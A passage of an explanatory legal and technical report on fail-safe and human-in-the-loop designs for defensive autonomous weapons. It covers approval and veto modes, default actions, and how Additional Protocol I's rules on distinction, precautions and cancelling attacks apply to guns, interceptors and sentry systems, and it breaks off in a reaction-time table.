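# Fail-safe and human-in-the-loop designs for defensive autonomous weapons under the law of armed conflict

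## What defensive autonomous weapons are and where a human can stand in them

A defensive autonomous weapon protects people, vehicles, ships or places. Once someone activates it, it can select and engage targets without further human action. Engaging a target means applying force to it, with bullets, an interceptor missile or a laser beam. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against missiles, rockets and shells that arrive too fast for a person to aim at.

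The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to these weapons as it applies to a rifle. Two of its rules matter most for design. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians who are directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. Precautions in attack require the attacker to verify targets, minimise harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. Both rules assume that a person exercises judgement. When a weapon fires by itself, the person must exercise that judgement at some point before the shot or within a few seconds. Much of the design problem is deciding where to put the person and determining what the defence loses by waiting for them.

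### The main families

Close-in guns on ships are the best-known defensive autonomous weapons. The US Navy's Phalanx combines a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, a search radar and a tracking radar on a single mount to destroy anti-ship missiles that have got past every other defence. Active protection systems defend armoured vehicles in a similar way, at much shorter range. Israel's Trophy, used on Merkava tanks, has small radars around the turret that detect an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile, and a launcher that fires a burst of projectiles into its path.

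Air and missile defence batteries cover a wider area. Israel's Iron Dome has its radar, control centre and launchers spread over several sites. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, so the crew can fire interceptors at rockets heading for homes or bases and let the others fall in open ground.

Counter-drone systems are newer and more varied, using guns, missiles, lasers, jammers or other drones to stop small drones. The US Marine Corps has given Anduril a ten-year, $642 million programme for one such system, the Installation-Counter small Unmanned Aircraft System. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Weapons Systems*, the system uses machine learning to detect, identify, track and defeat small drones at Marine bases around the world.

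Sentry guns guard a perimeter. The usual example is South Korea's SGR-A1, a fixed machine gun with cameras that Samsung developed for the border with North Korea. Public accounts differ on whether it can fire without a person's approval. Unlike every other weapon named here, it targets people.

### One engagement, step by step

By the time a low-flying missile appears, the crew of a frigate that carries a Phalanx gun has already decided whether to arm the gun, which mode to put it in, and which arcs to block so that it cannot hit the ship's own structure. The crew had more time for these decisions than anyone will have for those made once the missile appears.

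Detection begins when the search radar picks up a return. A person can do little here except watch the same picture on a display and notice if the radar develops a fault. Tracking then turns successive returns into a course, height and speed.

Identification is harder. The gun's computer compares the track with a target profile, the sensor pattern (such as speed, shape and radar signature) that triggers an engagement. The Phalanx mostly tests motion: whether the object is closing, is fast enough to be a missile, and could still turn and strike the ship. The gun cannot itself interrogate an aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder. An officer in the operations room may know things the gun cannot measure, such as that a friendly jet is due back on that bearing, and human knowledge probably adds more at this step than at any other.

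The next step is the decision to fire or hold. A person can make it on the spot, stand by to overrule the computer, or approve a whole class of targets hours in advance. When the gun fires, its radar tracks both the missile and the outgoing rounds and corrects the aim. The operator can cut the burst short but cannot recall rounds already in the air. Crews can, however, order some interceptor missiles to self-destruct in flight. The last step is assessment, when the radar shows whether the missile is still coming, and the computer or the operator fires again, moves to the next threat or stops.

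The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them by itself. The definition appears in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. It excludes weapons that automate only earlier steps, such as navigation, or that lock on to a target someone has already chosen. Close-in guns and active protection systems meet the definition, at least in some modes. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it covers landmines.

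### Approval, veto and what happens when nobody answers

In **approval mode**, the weapon fires only after a person authorises that engagement. In **veto mode**, it fires unless a person stops it in time. With **advance authorisation**, a person approves a class of targets, an area and a period beforehand, and the weapon engages whatever matches the target profile within that area and period.

Approval and veto can look alike to the operator, who has the same screen and the same few seconds in both, but they differ when the operator does nothing. The **default action** is what the weapon does when no human input arrives, when a link fails or when identification is uncertain. If the operator is distracted or a cable is severed, the weapon holds fire in approval mode but fires in veto mode. Choosing a mode therefore also sets the default, at least for when no input arrives, but the designer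 still has to choose defaults for a broken link and for uncertain identification.

Engineers call a design **fail-safe** when a fault or a doubt leads to the least harmful state available. A lift that loses power, for example, clamps its brakes and stays where it is. For a weapon, the equivalent is usually to hold fire, which prevents a false engagement, meaning a shot at something that is not a lawful or intended target. But if a ship's defensive weapon holds fire when a real missile is approaching, the result is a missed engagement, and the missile hits the ship. Holding fire is therefore less clearly the safe choice for a defensive weapon than for an offensive one, which usually loses only an opportunity.

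Military writers mostly use different terms. A human is "in the loop" in approval mode and "on the loop" in veto mode. "Out of the loop" describes a weapon that runs with no live supervisor, leaving advance authorisation as the only human decision. Writers use these terms loosely, though. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) uses "on the loop" for a self-aiming rifle that picks the moment to fire at a target its user has selected. It classes the Phalanx, Iron Dome and a sentry gun as "out of the loop", even though a person may oversee them, because humans react so much more slowly than the machines. It also says that the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop is one of degree. By the definitions above, a Phalanx with an attentive operator at the stop control is in veto mode.

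The US Department of Defense definition of autonomous weapons expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes this definition as its model of the standard view. It is safer to apply terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" to a weapon's operating mode than to the weapon itself. The US Army's Patriot air defence battery, for example, has a semi-automatic mode in which the operator approves each launch and an automatic mode in which the operator can only intervene.

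### Why a defensive purpose does not settle the matter

There are good reasons to include defensive systems in the debate over autonomous weapons, even though a gun that shoots down missiles seems far from the "killer robots" of public campaigns. The legal term "attack" covers violence in defence as well as in offence. The same hardware can also serve both purposes, since a turret that guards a base can be mounted on a vehicle and driven into someone else's town. Lundgren and Wood add that a basic definition should be neutral about use, and so cover purely defensive weapons, because tying it to one use would settle in advance the arguments that are supposed to follow.

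States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts, in which state delegations negotiate by consensus, adopted a report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) that characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system in paragraph 25. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the central sentence in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). That sentence covers weapons and other technology "operating together" where the whole "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without a human operator intervening.

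The word "capable" is important to the characterisation. During the debate of 31 August, some delegations wanted wording about what a system is designed to do. Ireland objected that this would create a loophole, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Before the group adopted the text, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record the understanding that the characterisation depends on neither the purpose of a system's design nor its primary function. The source for his statement is the United Nations transcript of that meeting, which is machine-made and has no official standing. The group had considered such proposals and had not adopted them.

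So a ship's gun is not exempt just because it is defensive. Read literally, the characterisation also covers a weapon whose automatic mode is switched off. A battery whose crew approves every launch all year is still capable of firing without them if its software includes that mode. A manufacturer who wanted to stay outside the characterisation would have to leave the mode out.

Paragraph 25 excludes systems that engage a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have chosen. The chair explained that the personnel behind the attack must have determined such a group themselves, for example a particular enemy formation. It does not include a class of targets from which the system selects the objects to engage. A commander who approves "anything inbound above this speed, in this sector, until midnight" in advance has approved a class, so the weapon remains within the characterisation.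 Ireland, following Brazil, had worried that even the narrower exclusion was too broad, because a person's assessment of a target becomes more out of date the longer the weapon operates.

The phrase about loss of life gives makers of interceptors little basis for claiming an exemption, even though an incoming missile has no crew. New Zealand's delegate argued on 31 August that "lethal" should refer to what a weapon is capable of, and that a particular use might only damage an object. Lundgren and Wood think the result is far too broad, because a system that engages only objects is still "capable of" killing when debris falls on an inhabited area. They are right that it is broad, but this seems fair for defensive weapons, because falling debris is one of the ways they kill civilians. Inclusion is also not a ban, since the characterisation determines which systems a future instrument would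 cover and not what the instrument should do about them, as France said in the United Nations transcript of that morning's meeting.

Sari raises a more awkward problem with the phrase "operating together", which is looser than the wording it replaced. Earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used "functionally integrated", which covered a component only if it was meaningfully linked to the weapon. In a modern air defence network, one radar may find the target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and this arrangement can change from one minute to the next. What counts as "the system" then changes too, as do the parts a state must submit to legal review.

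None of this is legally binding yet. Turkey stated for the record that it regards paragraph 25 as descriptive. It also reads paragraph 36, which lists measures of human control, as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The experts instead have 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and states will decide its legal form afterwards.

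### How armed forces use these weapons now

Armed forces currently use autonomous weapons more cautiously than the broad definition might suggest. The ICRC reports that they typically use them only against missiles and other projectiles, and against radars and warships. These targets are military objectives by nature, meaning that their own character makes them military wherever they are. Most of the weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene.

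"Most" and "almost all" are imprecise, and the ICRC is campaigning for binding rules. But because it wants tighter limits, it has little reason to exaggerate how restrained armies already are, except perhaps to show that restraint is feasible. The ICRC also says that these conditions do not address every concern equally well.

Some of these families fit the description better than others. A Phalanx on the open sea meets nearly all of it. Trophy has the right kind of target, but it is mounted on a tank that may be in a street with infantry and residents close by, and rockets arrive so quickly that the crew has little chance to intervene. A sentry gun that fires by itself fails the most important condition because it targets people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons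 could target people without a significant risk of violations, and it asks states to prohibit that use outright.

Counter-drone systems make several of the conditions harder to meet at once. The ICRC's position paper describes a recent trend towards loosening the limits on where armed forces may use autonomous weapons and against what, and identifies swarms and AI-assisted targeting as further problems. The Marine Corps programme involves bases, which have civilian staff and often a town outside the fence and ordinary air traffic overhead. A frigate in mid-ocean has none of these around it. The targets are also harder to classify. An anti-ship missile is always military, but the same model of commercial quadcopter may carry a grenade or a photographer's camera. Such a drone is closer to the ICRC's example of a hard case, a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to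 its route.

Together, these sources support the claim that counter-drone defence is moving closer to civilians and to ambiguous targets, but they do not establish that anyone routinely lets these systems fire in such places without human supervision. A list of functions such as "detect, identify, track and defeat" does not specify whether a marine approves each shot, and the ICRC's warning concerns autonomous weapons in general.

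## What distinction and precaution require of a defensive shot

Most of the rules a designer has to satisfy are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The Protocol addresses the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, and does not mention autonomous weapons. A designer therefore has to work out what those people must know and do, and build a weapon that lets them do so.

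The United States and Israel, which developed most of the weapons described above, have not joined the Protocol. Customary law still binds them. It consists of rules that states generally follow out of a sense of legal obligation, and it overlaps with most of the Protocol.

### The rules as design requirements

Article 49(1) counts defensive violence as an attack, so a gun that fires only at incoming threats has to meet the same standard as a bomber. Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction, which covers military operations in general, not only attacks. For a designer, distinction means that the target profile has to pick out something military, not merely something fast or close.

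Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective, those using a weapon that cannot be directed at one, and those whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991 were too inaccurate to use against cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may be lawful on the high seas far from shipping routes, provided its users can confine it there. Schmitt and Thurnher would also call it unlawful to leave off a sensor that distinguishes civil from military aircraft where civil aircraft may be flying. A designer who fits such a sensor should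 therefore hesitate to offer the crew a mode that ignores it.

The ICRC adds that users must understand the weapon they activate. In its view, activating an autonomous weapon without knowing what besides the intended target could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. The user needs to know how the sensors perform at night, in bad weather and against jamming or decoys. Machine learning makes this harder. The ICRC thinks a weapon is probably indiscriminate by nature if its targeting can change after activation in ways the user cannot foresee.

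Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Missiles, tanks, fighter jets and warships contribute by their nature, which is unlikely to change between when a commander arms a weapon and when it fires. A civilian bus that carries soldiers qualifies only by its use, and only while that use lasts. Judging an object by its purpose is harder still, because the attacker has to know what the enemy intends to do with it. The ICRC argues that a fixed target profile cannot follow such changes, and concludes that autonomous weapons can hardly comply with distinction unless their targets are military objectives by nature. Small commercial drones would usually fail that condition,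 because only their use makes them military.

When there is doubt, the Protocol favours protection. Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if in doubt about their status. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, and requires the attacker to presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. An airliner clearly falls under this second presumption, and a commercial quadcopter probably does too, at least away from the front line. It is harder to say whether an unidentified radar track does, because the presumption depends on what kind of object it is and the crew does not know.

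Neither presumption requires certainty. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, doubt bars an attack when it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in similar circumstances, and that attacker may consider the safety of friendly forces and the chance of a later opportunity. A machine needs an error threshold to apply this standard, and setting one is a separate design problem. Schmitt and Thurnher also see an advantage in machines, which need not protect themselves and can hold fire until someone shoots at them. That may be true of a robot on patrol, but a ship's gun protects a crew, and waiting to resolve the doubt puts the crew at risk.

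Article 57(2)(a) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. When choosing weapons and methods, they must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher read the duty to verify as requiring full use of any sensor, on the weapon or elsewhere, that would make identification more reliable. The Phalanx cannot interrogate a transponder, but other equipment on the ship can, so there is a good legal case for connecting that equipment to the Phalanx.

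"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military, a definition taken from treaty rules on mines and incendiary weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher treat it as a test of reasonableness. A commander need not send a surveillance drone to check a target if the enemy would probably shoot it down, or if the drone could spare more civilians elsewhere. Feasibility also depends on the time available. A twenty-second check is feasible when an aircraft is several minutes away, but not when a missile will hit in fifteen seconds.

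According to the ICRC, the use of an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. On this view, a user cannot claim that the law requires no check merely because the weapon was designed to be too fast for one, if a slower weapon would have allowed it. The rules may then require a weapon that lets a person intervene. Schmitt and Thurnher would similarly forbid an autonomous weapon expected to cause more civilian harm than a human-controlled one, if the human-controlled one was available, was as likely to succeed and posed no significant risk to its operator. An automatic gun is therefore harder to justify when a slower weapon would work, which is often the case against a small drone over a base but may not be against a sea-skimming missile.

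Under Article 57(2)(b), an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that civilian harm would be excessive. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, treats this as partly a design requirement, under which every autonomous weapon must be able to call off an attack, whether the evidence comes from outside or from its own sensors. If an officer learns that a track is an airliner off its route, the weapon needs a way to receive that information before it fires.

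The proportionality rule in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Because the test depends on expected harm, an attacker in Schmitt and Thurnher's example who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen has not broken the rule, provided that five would not have been excessive. In most mid-ocean interceptions, the expected civilian harm is close to zero.

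For operations at sea and in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions", which commentators usually read as slightly less demanding than "all feasible precautions". However, Article 49(3), as the ICRC's online casebook notes, extends the Protocol's rules on protecting civilians to air operations that may affect civilians on land. A Phalanx is therefore subject to the lighter rule in mid-ocean but to the full set in a harbour with a town behind it. Since the designer cannot know where the gun will fire, it is safer to design for the harbour.

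Under Article 58, a party must, to the maximum extent feasible, try to move civilians under its control away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and protect those civilians from the other dangers of military operations. An air defence battery is a military objective by nature, so a battery placed in a city to protect it may also draw fire on people nearby. A longer-range system gives its commander more choice of site because it doesn't have to stand as close to what it defends. Where a short-range gun must be used near people, sirens linked to its radar are one way to reduce the danger to them.

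### Which rules bind states outside the Protocol

In 2005 the ICRC published a study that numbered the customary rules it had identified. The study is not binding, but Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, use it as a guide. They accept that most of the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities reflect customary law.

| Rule | Protocol article | Customary rule in the ICRC study | Extent of disagreement |
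|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguish, and direct attacks only at lawful targets | 48 | 1, 7 | Little |
| No indiscriminate attacks | 51(4) | 11–13 | Little |
| Definition of a military objective | 52(2) | 8 | The United States accepts the wording but also counts objects that sustain a war effort, such as oil exports |
| Doubt about a person | 50(1) | 6 | Schmitt and Thurnher say that lawyers generally regard the presumption as custom |
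| Doubt about a normally civilian object | 52(3) | 10 | Lawyers disagree about whether the presumption is custom |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b) | 14 | Little about the rule, much about how to apply it |
| Precautions, including the duty to cancel | 57(1)–(3) | 15–21 | Little about the rules, more about what is feasible |
| Protect one's own civilians | 58 | 22 | The wording leaves much to feasibility |
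| Spare people who are surrendering or incapacitated | 41 | 47 | Little |

The disagreement over Article 52(3) matters most for counter-drone weapons. A state outside the Protocol would gain little by arguing that it has no duty to presume that a quadcopter is civilian. Some experts replace the presumption with a duty to assess carefully before attacking, but Schmitt and Thurnher call this a distinction without a difference. A reasonable attacker would hesitate in the same cases under either version.

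### Whether shooting down a missile is an attack

Article 49 refers to violence "against the adversary", which CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal case study from NATO's cyber defence centre, explains as violence directed against the opposing party's military forces. One could argue that a missile in flight, with nobody on board, has left those forces, and that destroying it is more like raising a shield than striking someone.

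This argument is weak. Article 52 expressly regulates attacks on objects, so blowing up an empty tank is an attack. A missile is also the enemy's property and is carrying out the enemy's military action when the defender hits it. The ICRC treats every strike by an autonomous weapon as an act of violence that must comply with the rules on attacks, and it names missiles among the usual targets. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) argues that a defender who turns an incoming missile back towards the enemy makes an attack. That case is easier because the defender uses the missile against the enemy. According to the article's notes, the International Criminal Court has not settled the outer limits of the term "attack". Its Appeals Chamber gave no unified account of the term in its 2021 judgment on the Congolese militia leader Bosco Ntaganda.

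Whether an interception counts as an attack affects which duties apply. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* explains that some rules limit any military operation, while others apply only to attacks. If an interception were not an attack, the defender would still have to distinguish under Article 48, take constant care to spare civilians under Article 57(1) and protect its own population under Article 58. The specific duties to verify the target, choose the least harmful weapon and cancel would not apply. Those duties matter most when the supposed missile turns out to be something else. A crew cannot rely on an exemption that applies only if it has identified the target correctly, so the designer has to assume that every interception is an attack.

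### Harm from falling debris

An interception can scatter debris from the missile and the interceptor over the area below, sometimes including an unexploded warhead. Gun rounds that miss also fall to the ground. The Protocol has no special rule for falling debris or rounds. If the interception is an attack, the general rules treat the harm they cause as incidental harm. The ICRC includes all direct and indirect harm that the attacker can reasonably foresee, and harm from falling debris is easy to foresee when the interception is over a town.

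It is harder to decide what to compare that harm with. Suppose a rocket would probably kill ten people in a block of flats, and intercepting it would probably injure one person in the next street. The proportionality test compares the injury with the military advantage of the shot, and saving ten residents is not obviously a military advantage. A strict reading of the rule could therefore forbid a shot that plainly protects civilians. Lawyers disagree even about the safety of one's own troops, which some count as part of the advantage, while Schmitt and Thurnher prefer to consider it under precautions.

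That result would defeat the purpose of the rule. A more sensible method is to compare the harm from the interception with the harm the missile would have done by itself. The Protocol does not state this net measure, but it fits the duty to minimise civilian harm. A difficulty remains, because the interception may harm a person in the next street who was safe until the defender fired.

*The redirection of attacks by defending forces* examines a related problem, in which a state redirects a missile towards people under its own control. It applies human rights law as well as the law of armed conflict. Its notes compare the choice with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people on to one. According to the notes, where debris endangers lives, the state's human rights duty to protect people from foreseeable threats may become relevant. This matters for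 interception because the people under the debris are usually the defender's own. Article 58 already requires the defender to protect them, as far as feasible, from the dangers of military operations.

A designer can reduce the harm by letting the crew choose where to intercept, by having the system hold fire when a rocket is heading for open ground, as Iron Dome does, and by using ammunition that destroys itself after a miss. But moving the interception point can weaken the defence, because a battery that waits until a missile has passed over a suburb may not have time for a second shot.

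### When the attack begins

An officer may arm a Phalanx gun for an eight-hour watch in which it fires for two seconds. If the attack is only the burst of fire, there may be nobody making decisions during it. If the attack begins when the officer arms the gun, the officer is the attacker and must consider everything the gun might fire at during the watch.

The ICRC takes the second view, while acknowledging that opinions differ. It regards each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack that starts at activation, the point after which the weapon needs no further human action. Its main reason is that people must make the legal assessments, and with an autonomous weapon they can only do so before activation. It also cites the amended protocol on landmines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. So the user must assess at activation whether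 every possible strike over the whole area and period would be lawful, allowing for foreseeable changes such as a flight scheduled to pass overhead at noon. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on what the weapon can engage and where.

On this view, the attack on a missile begins hours before the enemy launches it, and perhaps before the enemy has decided to. That is odd, but it matches how crews work, since the captain makes the important judgement when arming the gun. Each engagement is also a separate attack, so a crew cannot excuse an unlawful shot at an airliner by pointing to thirty good interceptions from the same activation. The ICRC allows users to consider strikes together only when they form part of one concerted attack, and then only to assess the military advantage.

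The alternative is to treat each shot as the start of its own attack. The duty to verify then applies at a moment when only the machine is processing information. This would not trouble Jensen, who argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it.

The choice matters most in practice for the duty to cancel an attack. Jensen says that the duty lasts until someone launches the attack, and he quotes an observation that nobody has ever been able to call back a projectile. If "launch" meant activation, the duty would expire as soon as the crew armed the gun, and a supervisor who saw an airliner approaching would have no duty under Article 57(2)(b) to intervene. Jensen does not draw that conclusion, since he requires autonomous weapons to be able to cancel attacks. The ICRC rules it out by treating the duty as continuing, and says that instructions given in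 advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

The most workable reading is that the attack starts when someone arms the weapon and that the duty to cancel lasts until nobody can stop the shot. That point comes when a gun's rounds leave the barrel, or later for an interceptor that the crew can destroy in flight. On this reading, the officer on watch has a legal duty for all eight hours, and a working stop control is part of complying with the law. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, also locates the human act at deployment and compares what follows to the flight of an artillery shell. The comparison supports treating arming as the start of the attack, but it is misleading about the period afterward. A shell is in the air for a minute or so on a course that someone chose, while an armed gun can wait for hours, and a person could still switch it off during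 most of that time.

### Whether the law requires a human decision at the moment of firing

No article of the Protocol explicitly requires a person to approve each shot. The main participants in the debate disagree about whether the rules imply this requirement, but their positions are closer than their conclusions suggest.

The ICRC argues that people must make the judgements the rules require and remain accountable for them, because Article 57(2) imposes duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and a machine cannot bear a duty. It adds that these judgements depend on context, since no formula fully captures the facts and values that determine whether a building contributes to military action or whether expected harm is excessive. The ICRC also relies on the state experts in the CCW talks, who agreed in 2019 that human judgement is essential to ensure compliance. But it does not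 say that current law requires a person to approve every shot. It accepts judgement at activation if the circumstances are narrow enough for the user to foresee what will happen. Its argument therefore supports tight limits on use more directly than it supports approval mode.

Schmitt and Thurnher agree that machines are unlikely to make these subjective judgements for the foreseeable future. They argue that this does not make autonomous weapons unlawful, because people still make the judgements at an earlier stage. Someone sets the values in the software, and a commander decides whether those values suit a particular place and time. The machine then calculates only when it must break off or ask for guidance. The legal test is whether the commander's decision was reasonable, given how accurate the weapon was, how quickly the surroundings were changing and how much doubt there was. The longer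 the weapon runs after the last human input, the harder it is to justify the decision to use it.

Both accounts place the human judgement before the shot and make it depend on how well the user can predict the result. They differ on how good the prediction has to be. The ICRC wants users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law. If that standard were taken literally, no soldier with a rifle could meet it. Schmitt and Thurnher require what a reasonable commander would expect, which is closer to how the law treats other weapons. Their standard also gives more latitude to a commander whose ship is in danger and who therefore has a motive to be optimistic about what the gun will do.

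Jensen goes further and rejects the premise. He thinks the law should require the best possible application of the rules, whether by a person or a machine. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target through cloud. The pilot never sees the target or analyses its legality, relying instead on the targeting staff, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. Jensen concludes that control in modern war is already spread across many people, and that responsibility extends to those who develop and approve a weapon. He is right about the pilot, but somebody on the targeting staff had chosen and checked that particular target. An autonomous gun selects a particular object that nobody has chosen beforehand, which worries the ICRC.

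States disagree about how much human control the law requires. Jensen reports that in 2019 Greece and Germany said the law requires a degree of human control over selecting and engaging targets. Britain preferred safeguards throughout a weapon's life and said that direct human involvement in every action might not be practical. Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, called human control a useful means of applying the law, not an end in itself. These statements are several years old, and the CCW experts' report of September 2026 now lists measures of human control, though it is not binding. With states this divided, it is hard to show that customary law requires a human decision at the moment of firing.

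Wood rejects the criticism that autonomous weapons violate distinction because they cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. He argues that distinction regulates attacks, which only people make, and that a weapon executes a process on someone's behalf. A bomb cannot tell civilians from combatants, and the law does not require it to, because the person who drops it must choose a proper target.

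Wood illustrates this with an enemy command centre where five to ten civilians also work. The attacker can drop a guided bomb that will kill everyone inside, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle, so it will probably kill three to five of the civilians. He stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. He argues that using the drone does not breach distinction, since the attacker directs it at a military objective. He also argues that choosing the bomb would be unlawful because the drone would do less harm.

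Wood's argument depends on treating the building as the target and the whole raid as one attack. On the ICRC's view, each time the drone selects a person is a separate attack, and some of the people it selects and strikes are civilians. The difficulty is greater for defensive weapons, because a defender may arm a gun before anything is in the sky or at the fence. Wood's attacker can point to a command centre, but the defender has only a target profile. If civilians regularly match that profile, there is no larger military objective to which their deaths could be incidental. Wood's general point survives this objection, because he accepts that a weapon's limitations restrict where people may use it. For a defensive weapon, lawful use depends almost entirely on that restriction.

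### A missile, an aircraft and a person at the fence

There is little disagreement about shooting down an incoming anti-ship missile. The missile is a military objective by nature, remains one until it hits something, and cannot surrender. The ICRC's conditions are easiest to meet here, and Schmitt and Thurnher's commander can reasonably rely on the gun. Wood treats anti-missile systems as needing no hard decisions about distinction, since their targets can "by definition" only be hostile. This is true of enemy missiles but not of everything that looks like one on radar, so verification still matters, as does where the debris will fall. None of these arguments requires a person to approve the shot.

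Crewed aircraft are a harder case. Fighter jets are on the ICRC's list of military objectives by nature, so even its restrictive position leaves some room for automatic fire at them, although people will die. The main difficulty is identifying the aircraft. Wood argues that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners and carry friend-or-foe equipment. However, military transports and helicopters are no faster than airliners, and fighters often cruise at similar speeds. Friend-or-foe equipment identifies only friends, and an aircraft that does not reply may be hostile or civilian, or may have a broken transponder.

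An aircraft also tends to leave the crew more time than a missile does, which makes more checks feasible. An officer can look at flight schedules, call on the radio or ask another ship's crew what they see. If the weapon is designed to fire before anyone can make those checks, the ICRC's argument about choosing another weapon applies fully. Schmitt and Thurnher would at least require the crew to use every sensor that helps separate civil from military traffic. They also point out that people misidentify targets despite good data, so having a human decide does not guarantee that the decision is lawful.

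Aircrew can also surrender, and Wood notes that a pilot may signal this by waggling the wings. A gun that measures only speed and heading would not recognise the signal. Article 42 of the Protocol also protects anyone who parachutes from an aircraft in distress. A minimum-speed test in the target profile would stop the gun from firing at the parachutist, but not at the surrendering pilot.

Whether a person approaching a perimeter is a lawful target can depend on their purpose. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy is directly participating in hostilities and is a lawful target for as long as that participation lasts. A camera would record the same movements in both cases. In case of doubt, the presumption in Article 50(1) applies and the weapon must not fire.

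Soldiers raise a further problem, even when no civilians are nearby. Article 41 protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot fight back because they are unconscious or otherwise incapacitated, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The ICRC says that gestures of surrender have no agreed form. Belgium and France, for example, read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle can produce much the same sensor reading as one about to raise it. Wounded people may lie still, crawl towards the enemy for help or wave incoherently from pain. An armed force that made large-scale use of weapons unable to recognise surrender or incapacity might also breach the rule against giving no quarter, which prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

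Wood replies that the law requires surrender to be clear, so no one has to guess at a soldier's intentions. He says some autonomous platforms can already recognise visual patterns such as a soldier laying down a weapon and raising both hands. Article 41 also protects the wounded whom an attacker *should* recognise as incapacitated, which depends on the information reasonably available. Wood says infantry clearing a trench have a stricter duty than a pilot who strafes it from a fast jet, because the infantry can see and hear the people in front of them.

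That comparison counts against sentry guns, because a gun fixed at a fence, with cameras pointed at the ground in front of it, is in a position much closer to the infantry's than to the pilot's. Its operators can usually add a loudspeaker, a searchlight or a person to watch the screen, all of which are feasible when someone is approaching on foot. Wood himself says that where fighters and civilians look alike, distinction often requires soldiers to hold fire until someone acts violently. A sentry gun that followed this rule would be slow to fire, so a person could approve most of its shots without much loss to the defence.

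Schmitt and Thurnher's reasoning would permit a less capable gun in a place without civilians. On a closed military border, the gun would not have to distinguish civilians from soldiers, but the next person to approach may be a defector or a wounded soldier. US policy was already more cautious than their legal argument. The 2012 directive they describe allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, but it excluded people as targets unless senior officials approved an exception. That exclusion was policy and was not presented as a legal requirement. For a sentry gun, though, approval mode is the only design that plainly satisfies both the ICRC's reading of the law and Wood's standard of what an attacker should recognise.

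## Approval, veto and advance authorisation, and the time each needs

Whether a person can approve a shot depends first on how soon the threat will arrive. This time is roughly the distance at which the defender detects the threat, divided by the threat's speed. Subtracting the weapon's reaction time and the interceptor's flight time to the target leaves the longest the crew can spend deciding.

### The time budget

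The curve of the earth limits how far away a ship can detect a low missile, however powerful the ship's radar. A common estimate of the limit, in kilometres, is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the antenna's and the missile's heights in metres. An antenna 20 m above the water can therefore detect a missile flying at 5 m from at most about 28 km away.

| Threat | Detected at | Speed | Time until it arrives |
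|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, slower than sound | 28 km | 300 m/s | 92 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, supersonic | 28 km | 850 m/s | 33 s |
| Rocket-propelled grenade | 100 m | 250 m/s | 0.4 s |
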